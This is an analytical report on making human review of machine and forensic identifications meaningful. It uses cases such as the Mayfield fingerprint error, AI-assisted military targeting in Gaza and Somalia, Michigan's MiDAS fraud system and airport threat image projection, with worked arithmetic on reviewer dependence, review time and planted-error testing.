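Examiners now had to record what they saw in a crime print before looking at anyone's known prints. They had to mark anything new they noticed during the comparison on a second photograph. Under this rule, Massey could have seen that Green had reinterpreted five of his seven features. Supervisors also chose the verifier. Previously, examiners could pick their own, and if the verifier refused to confirm the match, a supervisor could find another without recording the refusal.

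The FBI also introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. It used this for cases with a result for only one print, where a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed. The blind verifier comes from a different team and gets an unmarked photograph. A verifier who received only identifications could guess the first examiner's conclusion, so the laboratory also sends single prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive. Examiners said they couldn't guess. Most other identifications still went to a verifier who knew the first examiner's conclusion.

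The FBI did not fully adopt two of the inspector general's ideas. It gave up on slipping decoy prints into the work because they took too long to make. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* had also suggested that new examiners start over whenever a verifier refused to confirm a match, so that nobody could be talked into agreeing. The FBI still had the examiner and the verifier discuss their disagreement first, but if the identification stood, it then went to a blind verifier.

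The most encouraging sign of change is that examiners began to disagree with each other. Wieners told the original inquiry that he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. By 2011, every examiner interviewed had been involved in at least a few such disputes.

The FBI also had examiners do blind rechecks of 174 old identifications that rested on a single print found by a computer search, and the examiners confirmed all 174. This is reassuring, but finding no errors in 174 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%. A second examiner could also have repeated a mistake if the two prints were as alike as Mayfield's and Daoud's.

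### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

As part of the research that followed the Mayfield case, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues ran the first large test, reported in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The non-matching pairs came from difficult searches of the FBI's database. Examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of these pairs, or 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made at least one such mistake.

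The FBI has since replaced its search system with one that finds closer look-alikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on pairs from the new system. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2% of their answers on non-matching pairs, and one examiner made most of these errors. They wrongly ruled out a match in 4.2% of their answers on matching pairs. The examiners weren't told that 80 of their 100 pairs were non-matching (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

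In both studies, no two examiners made the same false match. Ulery and colleagues took this to mean that blind verification would have caught all the false matches. But Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu, whose abstract appears in Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), found that different agencies made the same false matches. They analysed a compulsory test taken by 125 fingerprint agencies, which included two pairs of close look-alikes. On one pair, 17 of 107 agencies declared a false match (15.9%), and on the other, 27 of 96 did (28.1%).

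If two of those agencies, picked at random, had examined the second pair without communicating, both would have been wrong about 8% of the time (0.281 × 0.281). Using Ulery and colleagues' 0.1% as the error rate instead would give one in a million. Two reviewers can get such a pair wrong for the same reason, even if neither knows what the other thinks.

*Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agencies were Chinese, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, because one of the two pairs had already misled 11 of 124 examiners in research funded by the US government. The main difference is that somebody had chosen these pairs because they were deceptive.

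Pairs like that must be uncommon. The two American studies contained 375 non-matching pairs. If one in a hundred were as deceptive as Koehler and Liu's, there would have been about four, and each would probably have misled several examiners. But the FBI's laboratory makes thousands of comparisons, so it can still encounter such a pair, as it did in the Mayfield case. Eldridge and colleagues expect examiners to meet more close look-alikes as databases grow. Look-alikes are hard to find, so examiners rarely practise on them. The team therefore collected about 5,500 marks from 100 volunteers and searched large databases for look-alikes that others could use in training.

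### The arithmetic of partial dependence

Most second reviewers are only partly independent of the first. Engineers who study nuclear power stations have a rough way to calculate how likely such a reviewer is to repeat the first one's mistake. The formulas come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980, final version 1983). In them, *N* is the chance that a reviewer working alone misses an error. The table applies the formulas to reviewers who would each miss 10% of errors working alone.

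| Dependence on the first reviewer | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | With *N* = 10% | Errors that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 14.5% | about 15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 22.9% | about 23 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

In the formula for high dependence, the second reviewer automatically repeats the first one's mistake half the time and otherwise works independently. Automatic repetition falls to one time in seven for moderate dependence and one in 20 for low dependence.

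Training reviewers helps less when their mistakes are highly dependent. If training cuts each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 5%, the number of errors out of 1,000 that pass two independent reviewers falls by three quarters, from 10 to between two and three. Under high dependence, it falls only by about half, from 55 to 26. A manager with a limited budget may therefore catch more errors by separating the reviewers than by training them.

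The shares of one half, one seventh and one twentieth have no documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Engineers have mostly kept using them unchanged, although the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed a newer model of how one person's failure changes the conditions for the next. The formulas are good enough for comparing two designs, but not for predicting how many errors will get through.

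In the 2025 fingerprint study, examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of matching pairs, and other examiners repeated 15% of those mistakes. If 15% is the chance that a second examiner repeats a given wrong exclusion, these examiners fall roughly between low dependence (9%) and moderate dependence (18%). They worked separately and never saw each other's answers, but they looked at the same pictures, and some pictures are harder than others. Hiding the first answer therefore reduces dependence but can't be expected to remove it.

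### Ways to separate the second judgement from the first

#### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer can examine the evidence and record a judgement before seeing the software's result. Green's seven marks are a good reason to do this, because his readings were more accurate before he saw the candidate. When software has searched a database, the reviewer can't judge a match before the software proposes one, but can still describe the evidence first. At Mill Street, the analyst could note the shape of the robber's ears and hairline before opening Lund's photograph.

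Having reviewers answer before they see the program's result doesn't keep their review independent if they can quietly change their answer afterward. Participants in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment answered first, but when they were right and the program was wrong, they switched to its answer about two times in five. The system could instead send every case where the reviewer's first answer differs from the program's to another person.

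That would delay many right answers if the reviewers were weak. Those participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own, and the program 92.3%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree in about 37 of every 100 cases, and the program would be right in 32 of those. The check would delay about six right answers for each program error it caught. With reviewers who are right 95% of the time, there would be about 12 disagreements, and the program would be right in only five. Every case also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do a full examination instead of glancing at a proposed match.

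#### Revealing information in stages

The analyst at Mill Street can compare the faces without knowing that the software ranked Lund first or that the police have arrested him before. She could see the still from the pharmacy by itself, then Lund's photograph, then the score, and finally his name and history, and write down her opinion at each stage.

The evidence for making a second review independent comes mainly from the Mayfield case. The inspector general concluded that knowing Mayfield's religion, and that he had represented a terrorist, had probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider their identification. Fresh examiners who knew neither fact could have looked at the prints again in April.

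Writing up each stage is slow, and the inspector general warned that the FBI's fuller records would require a significant increase in staff or a smaller caseload. To save time, the office suggested that examiners first look quickly through the computer's candidates and write up the crime print only if one looked promising. But this lets the examiner glimpse a candidate before writing up the crime print, and the FBI chose the stricter rule. Some correct matches will also stall because a reviewer who sees only a blurred picture can't decide.

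Someone still has to see all the evidence before the police act. A reviewer who compared only faces would not have learned how far Robert Dillon lived from the restaurant.

#### Hiding the first reviewer's conclusion

The supervisor at Mill Street countersigned a match knowing that the analyst had already made it. In a blind review, she would see the same two pictures without the analyst's opinion, mixed with pairs that the analyst had rejected. The fingerprint studies are strong evidence that this catches ordinary false matches, since no second examiner repeated a false match. It protects much less against a very close look-alike.

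Blind verification requires a second full examination, as well as reviews of rejected pairs that the organisation would otherwise have left alone. The organisation will also lose or delay some correct matches. In a study by Hicklin and colleagues, examiners shown two prints from the same finger declared a match only 62.6% of the time. Otherwise, they usually called the comparison inconclusive or the print unusable. A rule that requires two blind examiners to declare a match could therefore hold up as many as 37% of correct identifications. The real figure would probably be lower, because a print clear enough for the first examiner is likely to be clear enough for the second. The FBI limited the extra work by using blind verification mostly for single prints.

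#### Using a different source of information

Only other information is likely to expose a true look-alike or a wrong record, and the FBI had some. Its agents found no evidence that Mayfield had recently travelled abroad, and Green had established that none of the other prints from Spain were his. Both facts were more likely if Mayfield was innocent, though neither cleared him, since a bomber might travel on a false passport and several people might handle one bag.

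The agents gave more attention to his mosque and his former client. Mayfield's ties to them were also information from outside the laboratory, but they would have been the same if he had never touched the bag, so they could not show whether the match was correct.

The check can take as little as a phone call or, if it requires bank or travel records, several days, and it delays correct arrests as much as mistaken ones. The delay carries little risk when the police can watch the suspect in the meantime, as the FBI did with Mayfield from 19 March until it arrested him in May. It is dangerous when an attack may be minutes away.

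#### Appointing someone to argue against the identification

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later an American strike team followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours, convinced that the driver was preparing another attack, and destroyed it with a missile. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and found that the team had interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed. He also found that video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike, though he thought this was easy to miss. He recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the team's conclusions,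 a role that soldiers call a red team.

The Mayfield case shows why the job might need to be assigned to a particular person. Two FBI examiners noticed differences between the prints but handed the prints back because they had other work to do. An appointed challenger would have had the time to list the differences and a duty to report them. The challenger could also ask, using a test from an Interpol guide quoted by the inspector general, whether an examiner who counts a similarity in a blurred part of the print would also have counted a difference there.

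Said's recommendation came from a single investigation, and he did not test it. A challenger who watches the same video as everyone else may share their mistake. The challenger may also object only as a formality, or find that colleagues discount his objections because making them is his job. He would be more useful with access to a separate source and the authority to order a pause.

Using a challenger takes another trained person on every shift and at least a few minutes per decision. In Kabul there was most of a day to question the identification, although the team believed at the end that they had to act quickly. If a challenger can pause any strike, he will sometimes delay a strike on a real bomber. An organisation could limit these delays by having him start when the team first identifies the target, so that he has finished before anyone asks permission to fire.

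#### Showing the machine's reasons

Software can show why it reached its answer, for instance by highlighting the parts of two faces that it found similar. Such an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it seems to give the reviewer something to check. Green's chart for the Spanish police was this kind of explanation. It had 15 numbered points, five of which were not real, and no list of differences. In its warrant application, the FBI cited the 15 points and called the match a "100% identification".

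Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from explanations in their meta-analysis, so an organisation shouldn't count them as a safeguard. Explanations will probably do less harm if the reviewer sees them only after recording an opinion, and if they list differences as well as similarities. Reading them makes each case take longer. A list of differences will also make reviewers hesitate over some true matches, because two prints from the same finger are never exactly alike.

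## Matching the number of cases to the reviewers' time: Gaza, Somalia and Michigan

A blind second examination or a phone call to an employer takes much longer than glancing at the first reviewer's answer. Managers can work out beforehand whether reviewers will have time for such checks by dividing the reviewers' hours by the number of cases.

Suppose a military command has 1,000 proposed targets and 48 hours to review them, with 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day:

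20 × 12 × 2 = 480 hours, and 480 × 60 / 1,000 = 28.8 minutes.

Each target gets about 29 minutes if one person reviews it. If an imagery analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer must all review every target, each of them has less than 10 minutes per target, and meals and handovers reduce that further. The number of targets is realistic, since US forces hit more than 1,000 on the first day in Iran.

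The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked at a similar pace in 2022, when it used Maven to find possible targets for Ukraine's forces. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, that the corps passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. Over 24 hours, those totals average about one target every 20 minutes and one every five minutes. An officer told Manson that agreeing with the algorithm at speed felt like "Accept. Accept. Accept."

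### What a reviewer can verify in ten minutes, or in 20 seconds

The times in this table are rough guesses, but the differences between them are large enough for that not to matter much.

| Check | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Read the date of the record, or the person's name and sex | A few seconds |
| Compare the coordinates with a public map | 2 minutes |
| Compare an old satellite picture with a new one, if both are on the screen | 5 minutes |
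| Ask the analyst what the identification rests on | 10 minutes, if she answers |
| Have someone translate an intercepted message again | An hour |
| Order a new satellite picture and study it | Hours |
| Watch a house to see who lives there | Hours or days |

A reviewer with ten minutes can check the map and the pictures if somebody has already collected them. If she has to open several programs to find them, she may spend the whole ten minutes searching. Software could collect them for her in advance.

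A reviewer with 20 seconds can only read a fact off the screen, not check whether it is true. That can still be worthwhile if the fact is the date of the record, because a rule that sends old records back for a fresh look takes almost no time to apply.

Three reviewers with ten minutes each are not always better than one with 29. If all three read the same file, none has time for a check that takes 20 minutes. They use the time better if one checks the map, another checks the pictures and the third calls the analyst.

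### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known account of a 20-second review concerns Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. A separate system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), picks out buildings. According to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, +972 had earlier reported that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically".

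Reviewers have to check different things in the two systems. A building stays where it is, so anyone can compare it with a map or photograph it again. Membership of an armed group isn't visible in a photograph, so a reviewer has to go back to the messages, contacts and movements that led the software to flag the person.

According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence behind the lists. One of Abraham's sources said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male. Another source, B., spoke of "just a few seconds", as Common Dreams reports. +972 reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

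Checking the target's sex would catch few such errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and ten of those 100 belong to women. A reviewer who removes those ten names leaves 90 wrong names among 990, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

The number of names doesn't obviously explain the haste. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 10,000 names in 56 hours. The 20 reviewers in the invented command could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in a week. The published accounts don't establish how many reviewers the army had or how many names they had to clear in a day, but a large army could presumably have found 20. The army may have been short of time for other reasons, or commanders may have thought longer reviews weren't worth the delay.

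The Israeli army replied that the software's output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. This can be true even if Abraham's sources are right, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has still made the decision. The reply, as the Inquirer column summarises it, does not address how long officers took.

Abraham's sources could know how long they spent on a name and what they looked at, but not necessarily whether other units worked the same way. They spoke anonymously, and +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian before publication, according to Fortune (2024), so coverage in several outlets isn't independent confirmation. The army could know its written procedures and could count the approvals each officer gave in an hour, which would settle the question of the 20 seconds much better than a general denial.

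The 10% error rate is harder to assess. Someone must have compared a sample of names with better intelligence, and the result depends on how they chose the sample and whom they counted as a member. If the figure is right and commanders knew it, they had accepted about one wrong person in ten before any reviewer saw a name. With a program that scores people, they could have raised the threshold to get a shorter and more accurate list. The threshold commanders choose can therefore matter more than the length of the review, especially when the review is too short to remove many errors.

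### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and the news site The Intercept published an analysis of what happened in Somalia after the US military began using Maven there. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the military introduced the software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars compared the strikes it had attributed to US forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for this comparison.

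| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths goes with the increase in strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians (25 / 64 × 153). The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven to one in five, or from roughly 9 strikes to 31, but a difference that large between the shares would arise by chance about one time in four.

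These figures do not show that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed that standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, as Oladipo (2026) also describes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. Either change could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths without any software. The two years before Maven include some months under the looser rules, and comparing only those months with the months after December 2017 would be a fairer test.

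Later figures also suggest that the president's policy affected the number of strikes. According to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, American forces carried out 48 strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's. Maven improved and spread through the American military under Biden, but the number of strikes in Somalia fell by about three quarters.

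It is also doubtful that anyone in Somalia used Maven much at first. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson, who interviewed people involved in the project, says that the first algorithms flickered on and off, marked everything in view and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using them. A contractor sent by the Maven team later persuaded them to try again, but the software remained unreliable for years. Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong. Software that people had disconnected can't have caused many strikes or made strikes more accurate. The Intercept found no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm.

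The death counts are disputed too. In 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child hit in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Airwars works from outside the military and can't see the drone footage. Its count could also rise just because more people report deaths. But the official total is too low for any comparison.

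The military apparently can't separate the strikes in which Maven proposed or confirmed a target from the rest, which would be the obvious way to determine Maven's role. A spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

Even so, the arithmetic is relevant to anyone who approves strikes one at a time. A reviewer could have been just as careful in 2019 as in 2016 while the number of civilians killed more than doubled because there were more strikes. The reviewer would have noticed the increase only by tracking the total.

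### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The agency made some fraud findings using MiDAS alone and others with some staff involvement. The state later reviewed both groups of cases.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong or reversed |
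|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the Associated Press (2017) both reported the 93% figure. It is consistent with Government Technology's report that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency admitted its system had falsely accused about 20,000 people. The 47.5% is an interim figure from the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), based on about half of the 28,000 cases with staff involvement.

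Staff involvement was a poor safeguard, since the agency reversed nearly half of the findings that staff had contributed to. The staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the comparison can't show whether they halved the error rate.

In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. An employee who looks at the same average will also wrongly conclude that she committed fraud, however long he spends on the file. He needs the weekly figures from her employer, which the agency said were often difficult to get. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging.

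More time could have helped with many of the others. In 15% of the reversals, about 1,030 cases, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the information arrived after the decision, so waiting would have been enough.

The agency reversed the cases with averaged wages unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown. It had no adequate evidence that the claimants in the reversed cases had cheated, but some of them may have, so a reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest.

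The agency probably could have had people review all of the fraud cases. MiDAS produced roughly 50,000 in 22 months, or about 2,300 a month. The agency stopped letting the computer decide cases alone in August 2015, and in the first four months of 2017 it re-examined about 3,600 cases a month. Many of those reviews may have been quick, because the averaging alone decided them, and the agency may have moved staff from other work. Still, it was able to have people review the cases once it made that a priority.

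### Four ways to make the time fit

The hypothetical command with 1,000 targets and 480 hours can give doubtful targets more time in four ways. The threshold numbers are also hypothetical.

| Remedy | Time per target | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Review half as many targets | 58 minutes | 500 targets have to wait |
| Raise the threshold, so that 600 targets remain and wrong ones fall from 100 to 24 | 48 minutes | 324 genuine targets drop off the list |
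| Sort by risk: 800 routine, 200 doubtful | 15 minutes for routine targets, 84 for doubtful ones | Errors among the routine targets are harder to catch |
| Double the staff to 40 | 58 minutes | 20 more trained people |

Cutting the number of cases is the most dependable remedy, because it doesn't require anyone to know where the errors are. It does need a firm rule that targets nobody has reviewed by the deadline stay off the approved list. Otherwise, reviewers will be under pressure to clear the last few hundred in seconds each.

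A higher threshold removes errors and frees reviewers' time. It doesn't correct wrong records, though, since software can assign high confidence to a match between a building and an outdated entry. It also makes the remaining errors rarer, and people tend to miss rare errors.

Sorting is appealing because it requires neither more staff nor fewer targets, but whether it catches more errors depends on how well the command sorts. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of errors if they spend 15 minutes on each target, 50% if they spend 29 minutes and 80% if they spend 84 minutes. Without sorting, they spend 29 minutes on each target and catch 50 errors.

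| Wrong targets in the doubtful group | Caught there | Caught among routine targets | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 56 | 9 | 65 |
| 40 | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| 20 | 16 | 24 | 40 |

At these rates, sorting helps only if the doubtful fifth of the targets contains more than two fifths of the errors. If the command sorts no better than chance, it catches fewer errors than if it had treated every target alike.

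The Minab school would probably have gone into the routine group, because it was a fixed site that analysts had identified years before. A command should therefore also sort by the age of the record, the number of people living nearby and the harm a mistake would do, which are better guides than how sure the software or the analyst is. A computer can look up the first two for every target. The command could also give 40 routine targets, picked at random, the same long review as the doubtful ones. That would shorten each long review from 84 minutes to about 72, and might reveal a flaw in the sorting.

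Additional staff allow more time for each target, but they have to be good at the work. Experiments with face matching found large differences in skill between people with the same job, so 20 hurried recruits may add less than the table suggests. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had instead cut its civilian-harm staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant that gathers maps and old reports could save the remaining staff a good deal of time, but it can't replace a missing record or provide another person to notice mistakes.

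### The case for speed

Officers have good reasons to dislike all four remedies. An enemy missile launcher may fire while reviewers spend another hour studying it. A large opening attack can destroy weapons before the enemy moves them, and might end a war sooner, which would also spare civilians. Advocates of military AI add that a country that can fight this fast may deter an attack altogether. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would leave the United States no choice.

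Some people who worked on Maven also argue that faster analysis makes attacks more accurate. One wrote that the ten Afghans killed by the American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Software might have spotted the child on the video, but the team also misunderstood what the driver was doing, and recognising more objects wouldn't necessarily have corrected that.

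The argument from danger applies only to targets that are dangerous now. If 200 of the 1,000 could fire or move within two days, reviewers can start with those, and many of the others can wait until the third day or the tenth. Waiting has a disadvantage for the commander, because officers will leave their headquarters and crews will hide their equipment after the first attack. But a building the enemy has emptied is also worth less as a target, so the command might not need to bomb it.

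There is little evidence on whether a bigger opening attack shortens a war. By early April, more than five weeks after the first attack on Iran, US forces had hit about 12,000 targets there, according to Manson. The opening attack evidently didn't end the war, though nobody can know how long it would have lasted after a slower start.

Faster detection can protect soldiers, but it doesn't establish who has been detected. During a raid in Somalia, Maven detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every analyst had missed, which could have saved the soldiers' lives. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military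 rejected his claim.

According to Barakat, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the men inside. A commander can use the time that software saves in finding a vehicle to find out who is in it, or to look for the next target. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) describes finding more targets as one of Maven's goals.

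## Testing whether a check works

Reviewers who have enough time may still not use it to check anything, and a careless review leaves the same approval in the file as a careful one. The EDPS calls human oversight meaningful if it improves the decisions rather than being a procedural formality. Testing whether it does requires knowing which cases were wrong, and the figures that organisations usually collect don't include that.

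### What the usual figures leave out

#### Approval and override rates

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject, and the approval rate is the remainder. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10 of 1,000 cases, an override rate of 1%. That figure is compatible with very different reviews:

| Wrong cases among the 1,000 | What the reviewer rejected | Catch rate | Wrong cases that go ahead |
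|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 10 wrong cases | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 10 of the wrong cases | 10% | 90 |
| 10 | 10 right cases | 0% | 10 |

In the first row, both the machine and the reviewer are excellent. In the second, the machine is poor and the reviewer barely looks. In the third, the organisation would do better without the reviewer. Fear can also keep the rate low, because operators may hesitate to overrule a system when they worry about what could happen to them if it was right, as the EDPS points out.

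New York's police have a review much like the one in the second row, though it involves no software. A federal court appointed a monitor, Mylan Denerstein, to oversee whether officers stop and search people lawfully. Denerstein's *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026) reports that the sergeants and lieutenants who review stops found 99% of them lawful in the first half of 2025. The monitor's team examined the same stops and found 11% unlawful. The supervisors had objected to only 1%, so they caught at most about one in eleven of the stops the team found unlawful. Reviewers can honestly disagree about whether a stop was lawful, but the department's own audit section put the unlawful share at 8%, much closer to the monitor's figure than to the supervisors'.

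The supervisors' override rate also did not rise in units where more stops were unlawful. In the Neighborhood Safety Teams, which look for illegal guns, 25% of the stops that the monitor assessed were unlawful, and in another specialised unit 36% were, but supervisors still objected to only about 1%. An attentive reviewer rejects more cases when more of them are wrong. A manager who knows that one source of cases is worse than another can therefore test reviewers by comparing their override rates for the two, even without knowing exactly how many cases were wrong.

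#### Time per case

Review times are most useful for proving that a check didn't happen. If it takes five minutes to compare two satellite pictures, an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds hasn't compared them. A long review proves much less, since the officer may have spent the time looking for a file or left the case open over lunch. Averages are especially misleading, because nine one-minute reviews and one 51-minute review average six minutes, even though nine of the ten were too short to compare the pictures.

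A log of the pictures and records that each reviewer opened is better evidence, though it doesn't show whether the reviewer understood them. Written reasons can also help. Lane (2026), in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*, reports that phrases such as "rectangular bulge" and "nervous manner" recurred in New York officers' stop reports. In several instances, officers on the same team had written similar accounts of different stops, and the same supervisor had reviewed them. Software can easily find repeated wording, but a chatbot can easily vary it, so varied wording doesn't prove that a reviewer considered each case separately.

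#### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who each approve 99% of cases at random, without looking at any of them, will agree 98% of the time:

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802.

When two reviewers check the same cases, counting how many of the cases rejected by at least one were rejected by both is more informative than measuring how often they agree overall. If each reviewer rejected 1% of cases at random, without looking at the evidence, both would have rejected only about one in 200 of those cases. Careful reviewers with the same evidence should agree on far more of them. But careful reviewers can also make the same mistake, as when four examiners wrongly attributed a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield.

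### Planted errors in airport security

A planted error is a case that a tester knows is wrong and inserts into the reviewers' ordinary work. The share of planted errors that reviewers stop directly measures their catch rate.

Many airports test baggage screeners with a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether it was projected. If it was, the machine removes it and the screener inspects the bag again. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The system also alerts screeners when they miss a projected weapon.

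In the largest study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who were better at spotting the projected items were also better at spotting the real ones, so the technique can be used to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had about one and a half times the odds of detecting a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

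Threat image projection also overstates how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones, possibly because some of the projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a sample of the images, and 24% had visible flaws. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray.

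Fake-looking images were a small part of the problem. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners and found that odd angles did make weapons easier to spot, but that without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out bags with little clutter had a larger effect, lowering detection by about ten percentage points. This matters because a terrorist would presumably pack a cluttered bag.

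There is less evidence about feedback. Airports hope that it motivates screeners, and that frequent projected weapons counteract the tendency to miss rare objects. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average detection rate rose over the four years. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had got used to the pictures, since the airport was required to replace only a fraction of them each year. Feedback can also do harm, because a screener who learns that a suspicious object was not projected may assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing the covert tests, which also cover hand searches and pat-downs.

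The study has no figures on how often individual screeners stopped harmless bags, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. A test of reviewers should therefore also include cases known to be right and count how many the reviewers reject.

### Planted errors in face matching and targeting

To test whether an analyst catches false matches, a tester could replace the software's top candidate with a volunteer who resembles the person in the camera still, but finding good look-alikes takes a lot of work. After the Mayfield case, the FBI's laboratory announced that it would mix decoy non-matches into its blind verifications, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The office's 2011 progress review found that the laboratory had dropped the idea because decoys took too long to make. Reusing old cases takes less work. For example, a police force could reuse the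 file of a suspect who turned out to have moved, and see whether the reviewer asks who lives at the address now.

A tester can also change the machine's advice while keeping the evidence the same. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI program. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

For targeting, the best planted error is probably a real building that has changed its use, presented with its old database entry. If every analyst misses the error because they see only the entry, the test has still shown that the check can't detect an outdated record. Each kind of failure needs its own planted cases, because an analyst who is excellent at rejecting look-alikes may never question an address.

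#### Stopping a planted case from going ahead

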